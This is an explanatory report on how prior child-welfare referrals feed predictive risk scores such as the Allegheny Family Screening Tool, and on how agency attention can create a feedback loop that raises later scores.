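# Prior Referrals as a Predictor in Child-Maltreatment Screening, and the Feedback Loop They Can Create

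## How hotline screening works and where risk scores are used

Child-protection hotlines in the United States take calls from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Each allegation the agency receives is called a referral, and hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. A small number of agencies also give staff a risk score. The score comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses government records to estimate the chance of a specific later event, such as the child's placement in foster care within two years. The family's earlier referrals and investigations are among the main inputs.

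Repeated referrals may reflect real and continuing danger to a child. They may also reflect closer observation, because a family that deals every week with clinics, shelters and caseworkers has more people around it who might call. If a high score leads to an investigation, the agency adds the investigation to the record it uses to compute the next score, so past attention can raise future scores. How serious this is depends partly on what the agency records about a family and when.

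### From the call to the file

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a seven-year-old who comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. Every state requires certain professionals to report such suspicions. Professionals made 70.9 percent of reports in 2023, according to *Child Maltreatment 2023*, the Children's Bureau's annual federal count. The call creates a first entry in the agency's system, typically with the date, the allegation and the names of the child and the adults in the household.

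A screener, often with a supervisor, then decides whether to screen the referral in. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the latest federal figures, lists the usual grounds for screening out: the caller has not described abuse or neglect, there is too little information to act on, or the matter belongs to another agency. The teacher's call could be screened in or out. If it is screened out, nobody visits the home or learns whether the child was in danger.

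A screened-out referral stays on file for as long as state rules let the agency keep it. FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a think-tank paper, lists prior screened-out reports first among the stored data that could help agencies spot risk. So a referral that did not merit a visit can still count against the family at the next call. These referrals are also hard for outsiders to study because states send the federal data system child-level records only for children who received a response, as the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* explains. A researcher who wants to know what happened to the other children needs state or county files.

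A referral that the agency screens in goes to one of two tracks. On the investigation track, a caseworker interviews the family and decides, usually with a supervisor's approval, whether the evidence supports the allegation. On the alternative response track, the agency assesses the family and offers voluntary services. This track ends without a finding, and the agency must move the case to the investigation track before it can remove the child. Both tracks add a dated agency response to the file, along with the caseworker's notes about the home.

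An investigation ends with a finding. An allegation is founded (many states say "substantiated") if the evidence meets the state's standard, and states change their standards. Child Welfare Monitor describes two recent changes. New York went from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", and Texas narrowed neglect to cases that combine "blatant disregard" for the consequences with actual harm or immediate danger. The allegation about the hungry seven-year-old could therefore be founded one year and unfounded the next, even if nothing had changed at home. An unfounded finding doesn't establish that the child was safe, because young children often cannot say what happened and adults do not always tell the truth.

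The unfounded investigation leaves its own entry, also subject to the state's retention rules. It can leave entries for the seven-year-old's siblings too, because some states respond to every child in a household, including those with no allegations about them.

Services or placement may follow. Parents can accept services voluntarily or a court can order them; removal generally needs a judge's approval, beforehand or soon after. Services don't require a founded allegation. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, reports that 296,738 children with a founded allegation and 583,698 without one received services after the agency's response in 2024. About two-thirds of the children who received services therefore had no founded allegation, so treating "prior services" as a sign of proven maltreatment will be wrong more often than right.

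### How many referrals, and how many findings

The Children's Bureau published the latest edition of the federal report on January 16, 2026, covering the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's account of the report, agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, and screened in 47.1 percent of them. The children who then received a response fall into the following groups.

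| Outcome, fiscal year 2024 | Share of children who received a response |
|---|---|
| Founded ("victims" in the federal report) | 15.8% |
| Unfounded | 56.2% |
| Alternative response, no finding | 13.9% |
| No allegation about this child | 11.8% |
| Other | 2.2% |

The first row comes to 532,228 children. Among children whose allegation ended as either founded or unfounded, about 22 percent had a founded one. Multiplying that share by the share of referrals screened in suggests that roughly 7 in 100 referrals end in a founded allegation. This estimate is crude because the screened-in share counts referrals and the founded share counts children. Most of what makes up a long referral history is therefore material that no investigator has confirmed.

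Other sources give different totals for the same year. CWLA reports 4,087,496 referrals, and Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports 3.8 million. Several states cannot supply a count of the referrals they screen out, so the Children's Bureau estimates the missing counts. The lower totals probably omit some or all of that estimate.

The figures also reflect policy, though how much is disputed. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) report a 3 percent fall in the rate of founded maltreatment from 2023 to 2024 and find the long decline encouraging, noting that reports to agencies have risen over time while confirmed cases have fallen. The blog Child Welfare Monitor, whose author openly criticizes efforts to shrink the system, attributes the decline to changes in rules and practice. Its best evidence is the share of referrals that agencies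 screen in, which fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024. Its case on findings is weaker, as the author partly concedes, because tougher standards should have raised the unfounded share, which has hardly moved since 2018. The argument is much stronger for differences between states. New Jersey reports 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, and it is implausible that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much abuse.

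Even within one state, an entry from 2017 and an entry from 2024 may not record the same thing. Someone buying a model has no obvious reason to expect that one built on one state's files will work on another's.

Pennsylvania, home of the best-known tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), sorts less serious neglect concerns into a category called General Protective Services. The federal data exclude these referrals. In calendar 2024 the state received 176,496 of them and 41,070 child-abuse reports, so the federal figures miss about four in five. According to Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the AFST scores the kind of referral that is excluded, so national rates are a poor benchmark for it.

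Annual counts also don't show how many families acquire a record over time. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, estimated that 37.4 percent of all children, and 53.0 percent of Black children, experience an investigation by age 18. *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact* gives 28 percent for white children and 32 percent for Latino children. Kim and colleagues used a synthetic cohort, applying the rates observed at each age in federal records for 2003 to 2014 to a hypothetical group of children growing up. Their estimate therefore reflects past rates. It is also at the top of the published range, which *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* gives as 26 to 37 percent.

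Far fewer children have a founded allegation or a placement. De La Sablonnière-Griffin's *About 1 in 7 children will be reported at least twice* cites estimates of 12.5 percent and 5.9 percent, respectively, over a childhood. The "1 in 7" in the title refers to children with two or more reports before age 12. A history of earlier referrals is therefore fairly common, and much more common than confirmed harm.

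### The questionnaire and the predictive model

Agencies were scoring families long before they could buy a statistical model. Structured Decision Making (SDM), a widely used system, is a set of forms for successive decisions in a case. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, found it in 34 states and the District of Columbia. On a scored form, a worker answers fixed questions about the family, each answer carries fixed points, and the total puts the family in a risk band. Workers complete SDM's family risk assessment during an investigation, and earlier investigations of the household add points. A sample California form also includes an item on the caregivers' arrests.

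A predictive risk model needs no form because software pulls the family's records from the agency's case-management system, in some places along with jail or health records. The software then applies weights that the developers estimated from past cases. These models also use earlier child-welfare involvement. It is among the AFST's key inputs, and Samant and colleagues cite a commercial tool for reviewing open cases that, in New Hampshire, used both the number and the frequency of a family's prior assessments.

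The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees and helps fund state child-welfare programs, makes the most forceful case for replacing questionnaires with automated models. Its issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that questionnaires take too long, invite error and manipulation, and have "minimal predictive accuracy", while automated models are more accurate and more consistent. Samant and colleagues counter that a model built from an agency's past records can repeat the agency's past habits, so that the agency watches certain communities because it has watched similar people before.

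That second argument applies to questionnaires too, since a worker who counts earlier investigations on a form is also counting the agency's past decisions. But an automated model can use more of the history than a worker, who may miss an old referral or judge it irrelevant. The model can take in every stored entry about every person on the referral before anyone has asked whether a particular entry deserves any weight. The screener can still overrule the score, but because it combines all these entries into a single number, the effect of an old one is hard to pick out.

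### Which agencies use predictive models

Few child welfare agencies use risk scores. Samant and colleagues found that jurisdictions in at least 11 states were using a predictive model in 2021, though some of those models scored neighborhoods instead of families. In August 2026, StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* still reported that a handful of agencies used such models.

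The fullest recent list of places that have used risk scores is in *Recognize*, a leaflet by Safe and Stable Futures that advocates for the models. Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, confirms that call screeners and supervisors there have had the score since August 2016. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, by the research firm Mathematica, confirms the Los Angeles pilot, which the firm worked on. The leaflet is the only source cited here for Northampton County and Idaho.

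| Place | Decision that the model supports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Hotline screening | Allegheny County |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Hotline screening; quality assurance | Safe and Stable Futures |
| Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer Counties, Colorado | Hotline screening, assessments, in-home services, oversight of foster care | Safe and Stable Futures |
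| Idaho, statewide | Central intake; supervision of investigations | Safe and Stable Futures |
| Los Angeles County, California | Supervision of investigations already open | Mathematica |
| New York City | Unconfirmed | Samant and colleagues |

New York City is the least certain example of hotline screening with risk scores. Samant and colleagues found a model in use there in 2021, and a StateScoop article also lists the city as an adopter. But New York State runs the hotline, so the city most likely uses its model on investigations that are already open. The same article lists Oregon, although that state's Department of Human Services had already dropped its screening tool in 2022.

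A risk score's effect on the feedback loop depends a good deal on when staff see it. A score at the hotline can cause an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, which adds a new entry to the file. In Los Angeles, supervisors see the score only after the investigation has begun, so the score does not start the investigation, though it may still affect how closely the agency looks and what it finds.

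Some agencies have tried a model and given it up. In 2017, Illinois publicly dropped Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a commercial tool for reviewing open cases, because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (quoted in Samant and colleagues). Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma also dropped it, though Ohio and Oklahoma are now trying again with federal money.

### Federal policy since November 2025

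That money stems from Executive Order 14359, which President Trump signed on November 13, 2025, under the title *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*. In it, he directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of "predictive analytics and tools powered by artificial intelligence". The stated purposes are to recruit and keep foster caregivers, match them with children and direct federal funds well, and do not include hotline screening.

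ACF has read the order more broadly. It brought together people from 20 states to discuss predictive risk models, and on March 5, 2026, it published its issue brief, which lists hotline screening first among the models' uses. In a May statement, ACF counted both steps as work under the order. On May 28, it announced $6 million for pilots. The grant notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), again lists hotline intake first among the projects of interest.

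Two conditions in that notice are relevant to the problem of referral history. Grantees must monitor their models over time and recalibrate them by re-examining the relative weights of the variables and checking whether the risk thresholds suit the jurisdiction. This is sensible, but a model recalibrated on recent records will also reflect the effects of the agency's own recent screening. The notice also bars grantees, to the extent the law permits, from spending the funds on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear whether that ban covers an audit of racial differences in screening, so a grantee would be wise to get a written answer or pay for the audit from another budget.

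StateScoop reported in August that the ten winners are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot expected to start on September 30, 2026. Only some plan to triage hotline calls; others will work on placements or paperwork. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) describes risk models "tailored to local data and needs" but doesn't name the decision they would inform. ACF's head, Alex Adams, told StateScoop that every project the agency is funding is for "decision support, not decision making", and added that states outside the program can already claim a 50 percent federal match on certain costs. More agencies will probably look for a model before the pilots produce results.

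Two children can have the same number of earlier referrals for different reasons. One might have six because a hospital, a school and a grandmother separately reported injuries. Another might have six from a single shelter, where staff see the mother every day and reported missed meals and late pickups; the agency screened out four of those referrals and closed the other two as unfounded. A variable that counts earlier referrals would be six for both children. The first file suggests danger, while the second suggests close observation by staff, although the second child may also be in danger, and people who see a family every day are well placed to notice. Before an agency lets this count affect a score, it has to find out from its own records whether a long file indicates danger, close observation, or both.

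## Turning a family's record into a score

How much six earlier referrals add to a child's score depends on which parts of the record the model uses and how heavily it weights each one. Version 2 of the AFST is a good example because Allegheny County published all its inputs in an April 2019 methodology report. The report leaves out the weights, but the county supplies them on request.

### Which version is in use

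Version 1 ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and contained two models, one that predicted re-referral and one that estimated the chance of a court-ordered placement within two years. Version 2 kept only the placement model. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) report an update in January 2019, after the available data changed, and write that version 3 was in place after July 2019. Two of the three built the tool. In its April 2024 summary of the research, Allegheny County also labels scores from July 2019 onward as version 3.

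The ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, gives a different chronology. The county gave the auditors the weights in use in July 2021. They describe that model as a slightly altered version 2 and say version 3 came later. The disagreement may be only about names, since the auditors made up the label "V2.1" themselves.

These accounts don't establish which version of the tool is in use in 2026. Allegheny County says on its website that the tool is in use but gives no version number. Version 3 is the latest that any of these accounts mentions, so screeners probably have that or a successor. Before relying on the 2019 document, an auditor should ask the county for the version, the date of the weights and the current variable list.

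The inputs have changed mostly because the county's source data changed. Version 2 dropped the public-benefit records and most of the behavioral-health records, which no longer matched the older data the developers used to build the model. It added birth records and the current allegation, which version 1 had not used. Version 3 restored behavioral-health diagnoses, according to the ACLU. Every version has used child-welfare history.

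### The history variables

Version 2 gives weight to 126 variables. By a count of the printed list, 31 are history variables, meaning those computed from earlier referrals, investigations, findings, cases or placements. Most of the others describe the people on the referral, the current allegation, the child's birth record, and time in jail or on juvenile probation.

| What the variable records | Number | Whose records, and how far back |
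|---|---|---|
| Count of earlier referrals | 5 | Scored child: 90, 365 and 548 days; other children: 90 days; people listed as "other": 365 days |
| Any earlier referral (yes or no) | 2 | Scored child; alleged perpetrator; no time limit |
| Founded allegations | 2 | Other children: 90 and 365 days |
| Cases opened for services | 8 | Other children: 180, 365 and 548 days; alleged perpetrator: 180 days; scored child, other alleged victims, parents and "other": 548 days |
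| Placements | 6 | Scored child: at the time of the referral, and over the past 180, 365 and 548 days |
| Count of all earlier allegations | 1 | Scored child: 365 days |
| Earlier referrals by type of allegation | 7 | Scored child; no time limit |

"Other children" here means children on the referral who are not identified as victims. The software computes the full set of variables separately for each child, so a referral with three children produces three scores. A brother's history can raise his sister's score as well as his own.

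A child can therefore have a history through a parent before anything has happened to the child. Suppose the agency opened a case on a mother 17 months ago because of her older son, and someone now calls about her newborn. The baby has no earlier referrals, but the mother's case falls within the 548-day window for parents. If the caller accuses her, the perpetrator flag is also set to 1.

No variable on the list counts investigations, and none marks a referral as screened out or unfounded. A call that the agency dismissed in ten minutes adds as much to the referral counts as one that led to a two-month investigation. An investigation changes the history variables only through its results, such as a founded allegation, an opened case or a placement. The developers' method kept three counts of referrals for the scored child but no count of founded allegations for that child. The seven counts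 by type include earlier referrals for medical neglect, inadequate physical care and conflict between parent and child, but not for physical maltreatment or sexual abuse.

When the records needed for a variable are missing, the software enters a zero. Some groups of variables have an extra flag for missing data, but many don't. If the county has no access to Ohio's records, a family that moved to Pittsburgh after years of referrals in Ohio could therefore look much like a family with no referrals.

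### How the developers set the weights

The developers started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one referral. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had screened the referral in, and checked whether the child entered placement within two years. They therefore trained the model on investigated families, though the county uses it to score all families referred to the hotline. They attached 451 candidate variables to each record. They fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest, keeping all the children on a referral in the same portion. In version 1, siblings could be split between the two portions, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

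The underlying method is logistic regression. It multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of placement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

The x's are the variables, the b's are the weights, and the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Ordinary logistic regression finds the weights that best fit the past cases. With 451 variables, many of them nearly identical, it tends to fit chance patterns in the data too.

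LASSO regression discourages this by charging for every weight. It picks the weights that minimize

(lack of fit) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₁|)

where λ sets the size of the charge. Because the charge depends on absolute values, the cheapest weight for a variable that adds little is exactly zero, and the variable drops out. In Allegheny County 325 of the 451 dropped out, leaving the 126.

The developers chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on nine-tenths of the data, checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered placement has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. According to the ACLU, the developers then took the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of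 the best, which favors a shorter list of variables.

On the held-back records, LASSO had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for ordinary logistic regression. Two methods that combine many decision trees also had AUCs of about 0.76. Allegheny County chose LASSO partly because a plain set of weights is easier to install and debug. The weights are also easier to audit, since anyone who has them can work out by hand how one more referral changes the result.

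The variables LASSO keeps are a poor guide to which ones matter, though. If two variables carry nearly the same information, LASSO may keep one and drop the other for no reason a caseworker would recognize. This may be why the model has no count of founded allegations for the scored child. If that count was a candidate, its absence shows only that it added too little once the referral counts, case openings and placements were included. Founded allegations may still be informative.

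### One referral, four inputs

Suppose a neighbor reports a girl to the hotline, and the agency investigates and closes the referral as unfounded. Sixty days after the first call, someone else reports her. The first referral now adds one to each of three counts, which cover referrals in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and sets a flag for having any earlier referral.

The weights in this example are invented because the county's report omits the real ones. We assume they are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10 for the three counts and 0.30 for the flag, and that everything else about the girl gives her a 10 percent risk of placement.

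- A 10 percent risk is odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111.
- The four weights add up to 0.65, which multiplies the odds by e^0.65, or about 1.92.
- The new odds are 0.213, and 0.213 / 1.213 is a risk of 17.5 percent.

As the referral gets older it leaves one window after another.

| Age of the earlier referral | Inputs it still affects | Total weight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | Three counts and the flag | 0.65 | 17.5% |
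| 91 to 365 days | Two counts and the flag | 0.55 | 16.1% |
| 366 to 548 days | One count and the flag | 0.40 | 14.2% |
| More than 548 days | The flag | 0.30 | 13.0% |

The last row has no end date. With these weights, an allegation that an investigator could not support still adds three percentage points to the girl's predicted risk when she is a teenager, unless the county deletes the record.

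The example also leaves out some inputs. The same call would add to the 12-month count of allegations and could add to one of the counts by type, which never expire. If the second referral involves the same people, the first may also set the alleged perpetrator's flag and add to the 90-day count for other children and the 365-day count for people listed as "other". In total, one call could affect at least nine variables. The county describes the counts for other people as "aggregated" over everyone in the role, which suggests that an earlier call about three siblings might count three times.

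A regression can include one referral in four variables without double counting it, because it estimates all the weights together. If one referral 60 days ago went with a certain increase in placements among past families, the four weights should add up to roughly that increase, however many variables share it. On a paper form with points chosen by a committee, four items would each award points for the same event, and nobody would have checked the total. The overlapping windows also let a recent referral count for more than an old one. But the individual weights are easy to misread. A weight of 0.10 on the 90-day count makes a recent referral look unimportant, when its full effect is more than six times as large. If an agency deletes one of these variables and refits the model, the others may absorb most of its weight.

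Joint estimation also can't separate families with the same inputs. The two children discussed earlier each had six prior referrals, but one had reported injuries and the other was seen daily by shelter staff. If all six calls came between three months and a year ago, each call adds 0.25 and the flag adds 0.30, for a total of 1.80. This raises the predicted probability for both children from 10 percent to 40 percent. Other variables, such as a case opening, a placement or the current allegation, might still distinguish them. A founded finding about the child could not do so directly, because version 2 has no variable for it.

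Repeat calls about a single incident could also inflate a family's referral count, though the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the evaluators merged referrals that arrived within 14 days of one another into a single "episode", and more than 95 percent of episodes contained only one referral. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the county sometimes combines several calls about the same incident into one referral. But a 14-day rule doesn't merge calls from a dispute that produces one every other month. The county cited custody fights, with their frequent calls about the same issue, as a reason for distrusting its old re-referral model. Version 2 still counts earlier referrals, so it is open to the same problem.

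### From a probability to a default decision

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the 17.5 percent. The software converts each child's probability into this score, and each score covers 5 percent of the child-referral records that the developers used to set the scale. A 20 means that the child's estimated risk is in the top 5 percent of those records. In the county's test data, about 55 percent of the referrals with a 20 ended in placement.

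Each score band holds an equal share of children, but risk does not rise equally from one band to the next. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, reports predicted chances of placement of under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. On average, the predicted chance rises by about one percentage point per step from 1 to 15 and about seven per step from 15 to 20. On that scale, the girl with the unfounded referral would probably move from below 15 to above it, and the flag alone might add a band or two for as long as it lasts.

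The referral then takes the score of its highest-scoring child. If a caller reports a toddler with no history, and the toddler's teenage brother came home from foster care last year, the screener gets the brother's score. Taking the maximum raises referral scores overall. The scale is set so that only 15 percent of child-referral records score 18 or more, but about 24 percent of referrals met version 2's high-risk rule, which requires such a score and also sets an age limit.

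The High-Risk Protocol applied when a referral's score was above 17 and at least one child was 16 or younger. The screener saw the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the referral went to investigation unless a supervisor overrode the default and gave a written reason. The software recommended screening out a referral if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, which covered 4 percent of referrals. For the remaining 72 percent, the screener saw the number and no recommendation. These defaults affected only General Protective Services referrals, because state law requires the county to investigate every referral in the child-abuse category.

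The county has since widened the low-risk rule. As Allegheny County described the policy in April 2024, the software defaults to screening out when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Rittenhouse and colleagues date that change to October 2019. The high-risk rule still starts at 18 and now requires a child "younger than 16", though this may only be a correction of the wording, since version 2's screen already used "Under Age 16". Because of these cutoffs, a few tenths of log-odds from old referrals can make an investigation the default for a family at 17, but they make little difference to a family in the middle of the scale, where the screener decides with no recommendation either way.

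### Why earlier referrals predict so well

Referral history is useful to a model partly because the data exist. A variable can help rank families only if it differs among them, and referral history does. In the sample that Grimon and Mills studied, 71 percent of the children had a family history with the agency, in varying amounts. More alarming facts are often too rare to help. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of another child-risk model in which the records showed maternal substance abuse for 0.3 percent of cases. The auditors advised removing the variable because the model could not estimate its weight reliably. In the same model, children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction.

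Referral history is also recent. Referral counts change with each call and cover the months just before the decision, while a birth record describes the family on one day, perhaps 12 years ago. Recency matters because the task is to predict the next two years. If a mother has relapsed or a violent partner has moved back in, a new referral may be the first record of it in any county database.

The third explanation is that earlier referrals predict placement accurately partly because of the agency's own behavior. A placement is a decision by the agency and a court, and it usually starts with a referral and an investigation. A family that attracts many calls gives the agency many occasions over two years to find grounds for removing a child, so it would be more likely to have a child placed than a family with equally endangered children and fewer callers. Staff who know the file may also treat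 a long history as a reason to act. Allegheny County concedes that there are "valid concerns" that such models predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk, and it checked the scores against hospital records for that reason.

The most direct published statement on how much accuracy comes from a family's history is in *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills. It cites the developers' report that most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from past child-protection involvement of the child and the household, but gives no figure. The tool's design is also evidence, because the model does not use the current allegation and still has an AUC of 0.76. The paper puts the AUC of Allegheny County's tool, the AFST, at 0.72, based on an internal county report from 2019, although the AFST uses a wider range of records. That comparison is loose, since the developers fitted the Colorado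 model on about 500,000 child-referral records from across the state.

A California research project went further and built a model from child-protection records alone. Allegheny County reports that 74.9 percent of the children the model scored in the riskiest 7 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group rated very high risk on the Structured Decision Making questionnaire. So a model can predict foster care placement fairly well from the agency's own files. But those files contain more than old referrals, and placement is again an outcome the agency itself decides.

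The ACLU came closest to a proper test when it refitted the AFST without certain groups of inputs. Removing the juvenile-probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and removing the flags for ever having been in systems such as jail or probation had the same effect. The ACLU did not try removing referral history. These small drops don't show that the AUC depends mainly on referral history, because removing any group of variables may barely change the AUC if the remaining variables can supply the same information.

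A buyer can ask the developer to run the missing test by refitting the model on the same records twice, once without the 31 history variables and once with only those variables. The buyer should ask to see more than the AUC, because two models can be equally accurate on average and still lead to investigations of different homes. When the ACLU removed the probation data, the AUC hardly changed, but the share of probation-involved households labeled high risk fell by more than 10 percent.

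## How past investigations can raise future scores

Refitting a model without its history variables would show how much the score depends on a family's record, but not what the record measures. A count of referrals reflects both the danger to the child and the number of people able to notice it and willing to report it.

### Why a count can't separate danger from attention

Let h be the number of harmful incidents in a family each year, p the chance that someone reports each one, and m the number of mistaken reports. Then

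expected referrals per year = h × p + m

Two invented families show the difficulty.

| Family | Harmful incidents (h) | Chance of a report (p) | Mistaken reports (m) | Expected referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Baker | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The Adams children suffer twice as much harm as the Baker children, but both families can expect 0.15 referrals a year, or about one every seven years. The rates are equal because people around the Adamses miss half the harm to the children, while people around the Bakers catch most of it and occasionally report harm that didn't happen.

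Twenty years of data would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't show which combination of h, p and m produced it, because many combinations give the same figure. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it takes information from outside the count, such as an independent measure of harm. Criminologists get some from victim surveys. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a national survey in which victims had reported 61 percent of aggravated assaults but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. A hotline has no such figure for the Adamses or the Bakers. Comparison with similar places gives weaker evidence. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a way to find areas whose crime reports look unusual compared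 with those of similar areas, but that difference is not an estimate of the unreported crime.

The count has some value. If p and m were the same for every family, families with more referrals would on average have more harm. How misleading the count is depends on how much p and m vary between families, and the agency's own actions can change both.

### Four ways that attention can reach the score

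An agency may have any one of the following four processes without the others, so each needs its own check.

Every referral adds to the count, whatever the agency concludes about it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) attributes the AFST's use of earlier reports, "substantiated or not", to their predictive power. Past attention raises a family's score in this way only if the family draws reports that the danger to its children doesn't explain and the model gives those reports positive weight. Deletion limits the effect, since by the county's account an unfounded report leaves the case-management system after 485 days. The longest window in version 2 is 548 days, so if the county deletes on time, an unfounded report drops out of even that count before the window ends and can't set the "any earlier referral" flag permanently. A founded report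 can stay for more than five years, or until the child turns 23. This carry-over isn't yet a feedback loop, because the score hasn't caused anything.

The loop begins when a high score leads to an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, and the investigation adds records that the model uses. On the first step, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that after the AFST was introduced, screeners became more likely to screen in the highest-scoring referrals and less likely to screen in the lowest-scoring ones. The second step is less certain because version 2 registers an investigation only through its results, such as a founded allegation or an opened case. Investigators in Allegheny County never see the score, so it can't directly influence their findings, but it can still prompt an investigation that leads to a finding that would not otherwise have been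 made.

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used more than a million investigations from 121 counties to study the effects of adopting risk-scoring tools. Founded allegations fell among Black and Hispanic children and rose among high-risk children. A feedback loop would produce this rise, but so would a good tool that sends investigators to the children in most danger. A loop can also keep scores low. If a low score leads the agency to screen out a referral about a child who is being hurt, there is no investigation and so no finding to raise the child's next score.

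An investigation can also change who sees the family. Caseworkers send parents to classes, drug treatment and home-visiting programs, where many of the staff must by law report suspected maltreatment. Samant and colleagues point to Hello Baby, an Allegheny County program for newborns, which acknowledges in its published answers that working with service providers may increase a family's risk of a report. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analyzed notes from a Midwestern agency and concluded that caseworkers over-surveilled the parents. Those families had founded allegations and were already receiving services, so the notes are little evidence about a family whose investigation closed after a month. New contacts lengthen a family's record only if they continue after the investigation and lead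 to reports that nobody else would have made. Some of those reports will be mistaken, which raises m, and others will be true, which raises p and may protect the child. Both kinds make the family's count harder to compare with another family's.

Retraining differs from the other three because it changes the model's weights instead of its inputs. Suppose an agency refits its model on records from years when the score already guided screening. Screeners will have sent investigators to more of the families with long histories, giving the agency more chances to remove those families' children. The refitted model may then give history more weight than the original did. This can happen only if the agency refits on records made after launch and the model predicts an outcome that depends on decisions the score influenced. It did not affect version 2 of the AFST, because the developers' records all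 predate the tool. The new federal grantees may face this problem soon, because they have to recalibrate their models during the pilots.

The feedback loop predates screening software. Grimon and Mills describe screeners who must decide within minutes, using the caller's concern and the family's history with the agency. A screener who treats a long history as a reason to investigate creates the same loop. Before the AFST, Allegheny County already required screeners to review the relevant records, though they found it hard to make sense of them all, according to a document from the county's Department of Human Services. They screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases and screened out one in four of the children with the highest scores. The tool has brought decisions closer to the score, which depends partly on history, so it has probably strengthened the link between a long record and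 an investigation. An evaluation of the tool should measure that change, because comparing the tool with screening that ignores history would attribute to it a loop that already existed.

### When a gap lasts and when it grows

A simple model shows how much these processes could matter. Let the report rate be the average number of reports per family per year in some group, and suppose that

next year's rate = b + g × this year's rate

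The base rate b is the number of reports that would come in each year regardless of what happened the year before. The feedback term g is the number of extra reports next year that each report this year causes, by any route. As long as g is below 1, the yearly number of reports settles at b / (1 − g).

If two neighborhoods, East and West, start at their base rates of 0.30 and 0.20, and g is 0.5 for both, their rates rise to 0.45 and 0.30 the next year and to 0.525 and 0.35 the year after. They level off at 0.60 and 0.40. The gap between them doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, while East's rate stays at 1.5 times West's. With g at 0.05, the gap levels off at 0.105, hardly wider than it would be without feedback.

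| Feedback | East, long run | West, long run | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| g = 0.05 in both | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.105 | 1.5 |
| g = 0.5 in both | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| g = 0.5 in East, 0.3 in West | 0.60 | 0.286 | 0.314 | 2.1 |
| g = 0.5 above a cutoff of 0.25, 0.05 below it | 0.60 | 0.211 | 0.389 | 2.85 |

The ratio moves away from 1.5 only in the last two rows, where the neighborhoods have different values of g. The values could differ if investigated families in East go to programs staffed by mandated reporters while those in West see private therapists who rarely file reports. Different values of g can even create a gap between neighborhoods that start out equal. If both had a base of 0.20, g values of 0.5 and 0.3 would raise them to 0.40 and 0.286.

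A cutoff produces different values of g even if no one means to treat the neighborhoods differently. In the last row, the agency investigates heavily wherever the rate is above 0.25, and each report there leads to more follow-on reports. East starts above the cutoff and climbs to 0.60, while West starts below it and stays below it. A real cutoff applies to families instead of neighborhoods, but the effect is similar, because a neighborhood with a higher base has more families over the cutoff and so a higher average g.

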